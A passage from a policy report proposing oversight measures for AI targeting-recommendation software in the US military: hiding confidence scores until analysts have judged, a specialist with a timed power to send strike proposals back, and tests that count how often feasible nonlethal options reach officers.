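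Talbert would also hide the AI's confidence score until an analyst has recorded an initial judgment. Similarly, the officer could see the four ways of affecting the relay in no particular order, mark a preference, and only then see the software's ranking. For a target that may move within minutes, the software should show the ranking at once.

Units might not have to wait for Palantir to build such a screen. Stenson reports that the Army is developing a course in building Maven tools with little or no code. A captain who had taken it might be able to build a rough version.

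### A specialist who can send a proposal back

Salas and the Joint Staff's trainers wanted nonkinetic experts involved early. Giving one of those experts a formal place in the approval chain goes further than they proposed and is this report's inference. Talbert's proposal to separate the analyst who finds a target from the commander who authorizes lethal action is a partial precedent.

The specialist would have a fixed time, perhaps ten minutes for a target planned in advance, to send a proposal back with a workable alternative. If the specialist did not respond in that time, the proposal would go ahead, so nobody could use this step to block a strike indefinitely. The commander would still choose between the options.

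Even so, adding another person to the chain could cause delays, and troops under fire cannot wait for a cyber officer to read a file. The specialist could review only "deliberate" airstrikes, using the distinction US Africa Command makes between "deliberate" and "defensive" strikes, as described by CBS News.

One specialist covering 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, so the headquarters would need several specialists or would have to have them review only the targets whose files list a feasible nonlethal option or a danger to civilians. Later leaders could also abolish the posts, as happened with much of the civilian harm staff, unless Congress wrote the posts into law.

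### Tests that count what officers see

The Air Force has counted how many options its experimental software produces and how many are valid. It could also count how often a feasible nonlethal option reaches the officer and how often the officer chooses it. This suggestion, too, is an inference and not a published proposal.

Testers could start with 100 target problems. A panel of specialists would decide beforehand which ones have a feasible nonlethal option, say 40. Suppose the software includes such an option among its first three suggestions in 30 of those 40 cases, and officers choose it in 12. Developers could check the ten misses for missing data or a badly chosen score. They would also need to review the 18 cases in which officers saw the option and preferred something else, because bombing may have been the better choice.

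For that reason, only the share of options shown should count toward passing the test. If developers had to raise the share chosen, they could do so by making jamming look better than it is. The other 60 problems would help detect a program that suggests jamming for every target, since it would do well on the 40 and badly on these.

Specialists will disagree about what is feasible, so the panel should record its disagreements and testers should leave out the most doubtful cases. With only 40 cases, a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so another program that scored 80 percent might be no better.

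The Pentagon's test office would be the obvious place to run such tests. The Senate committee would have the office check that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments", but a program built to rank bombs could meet that standard by ranking them well. The office may also struggle to take on new work. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
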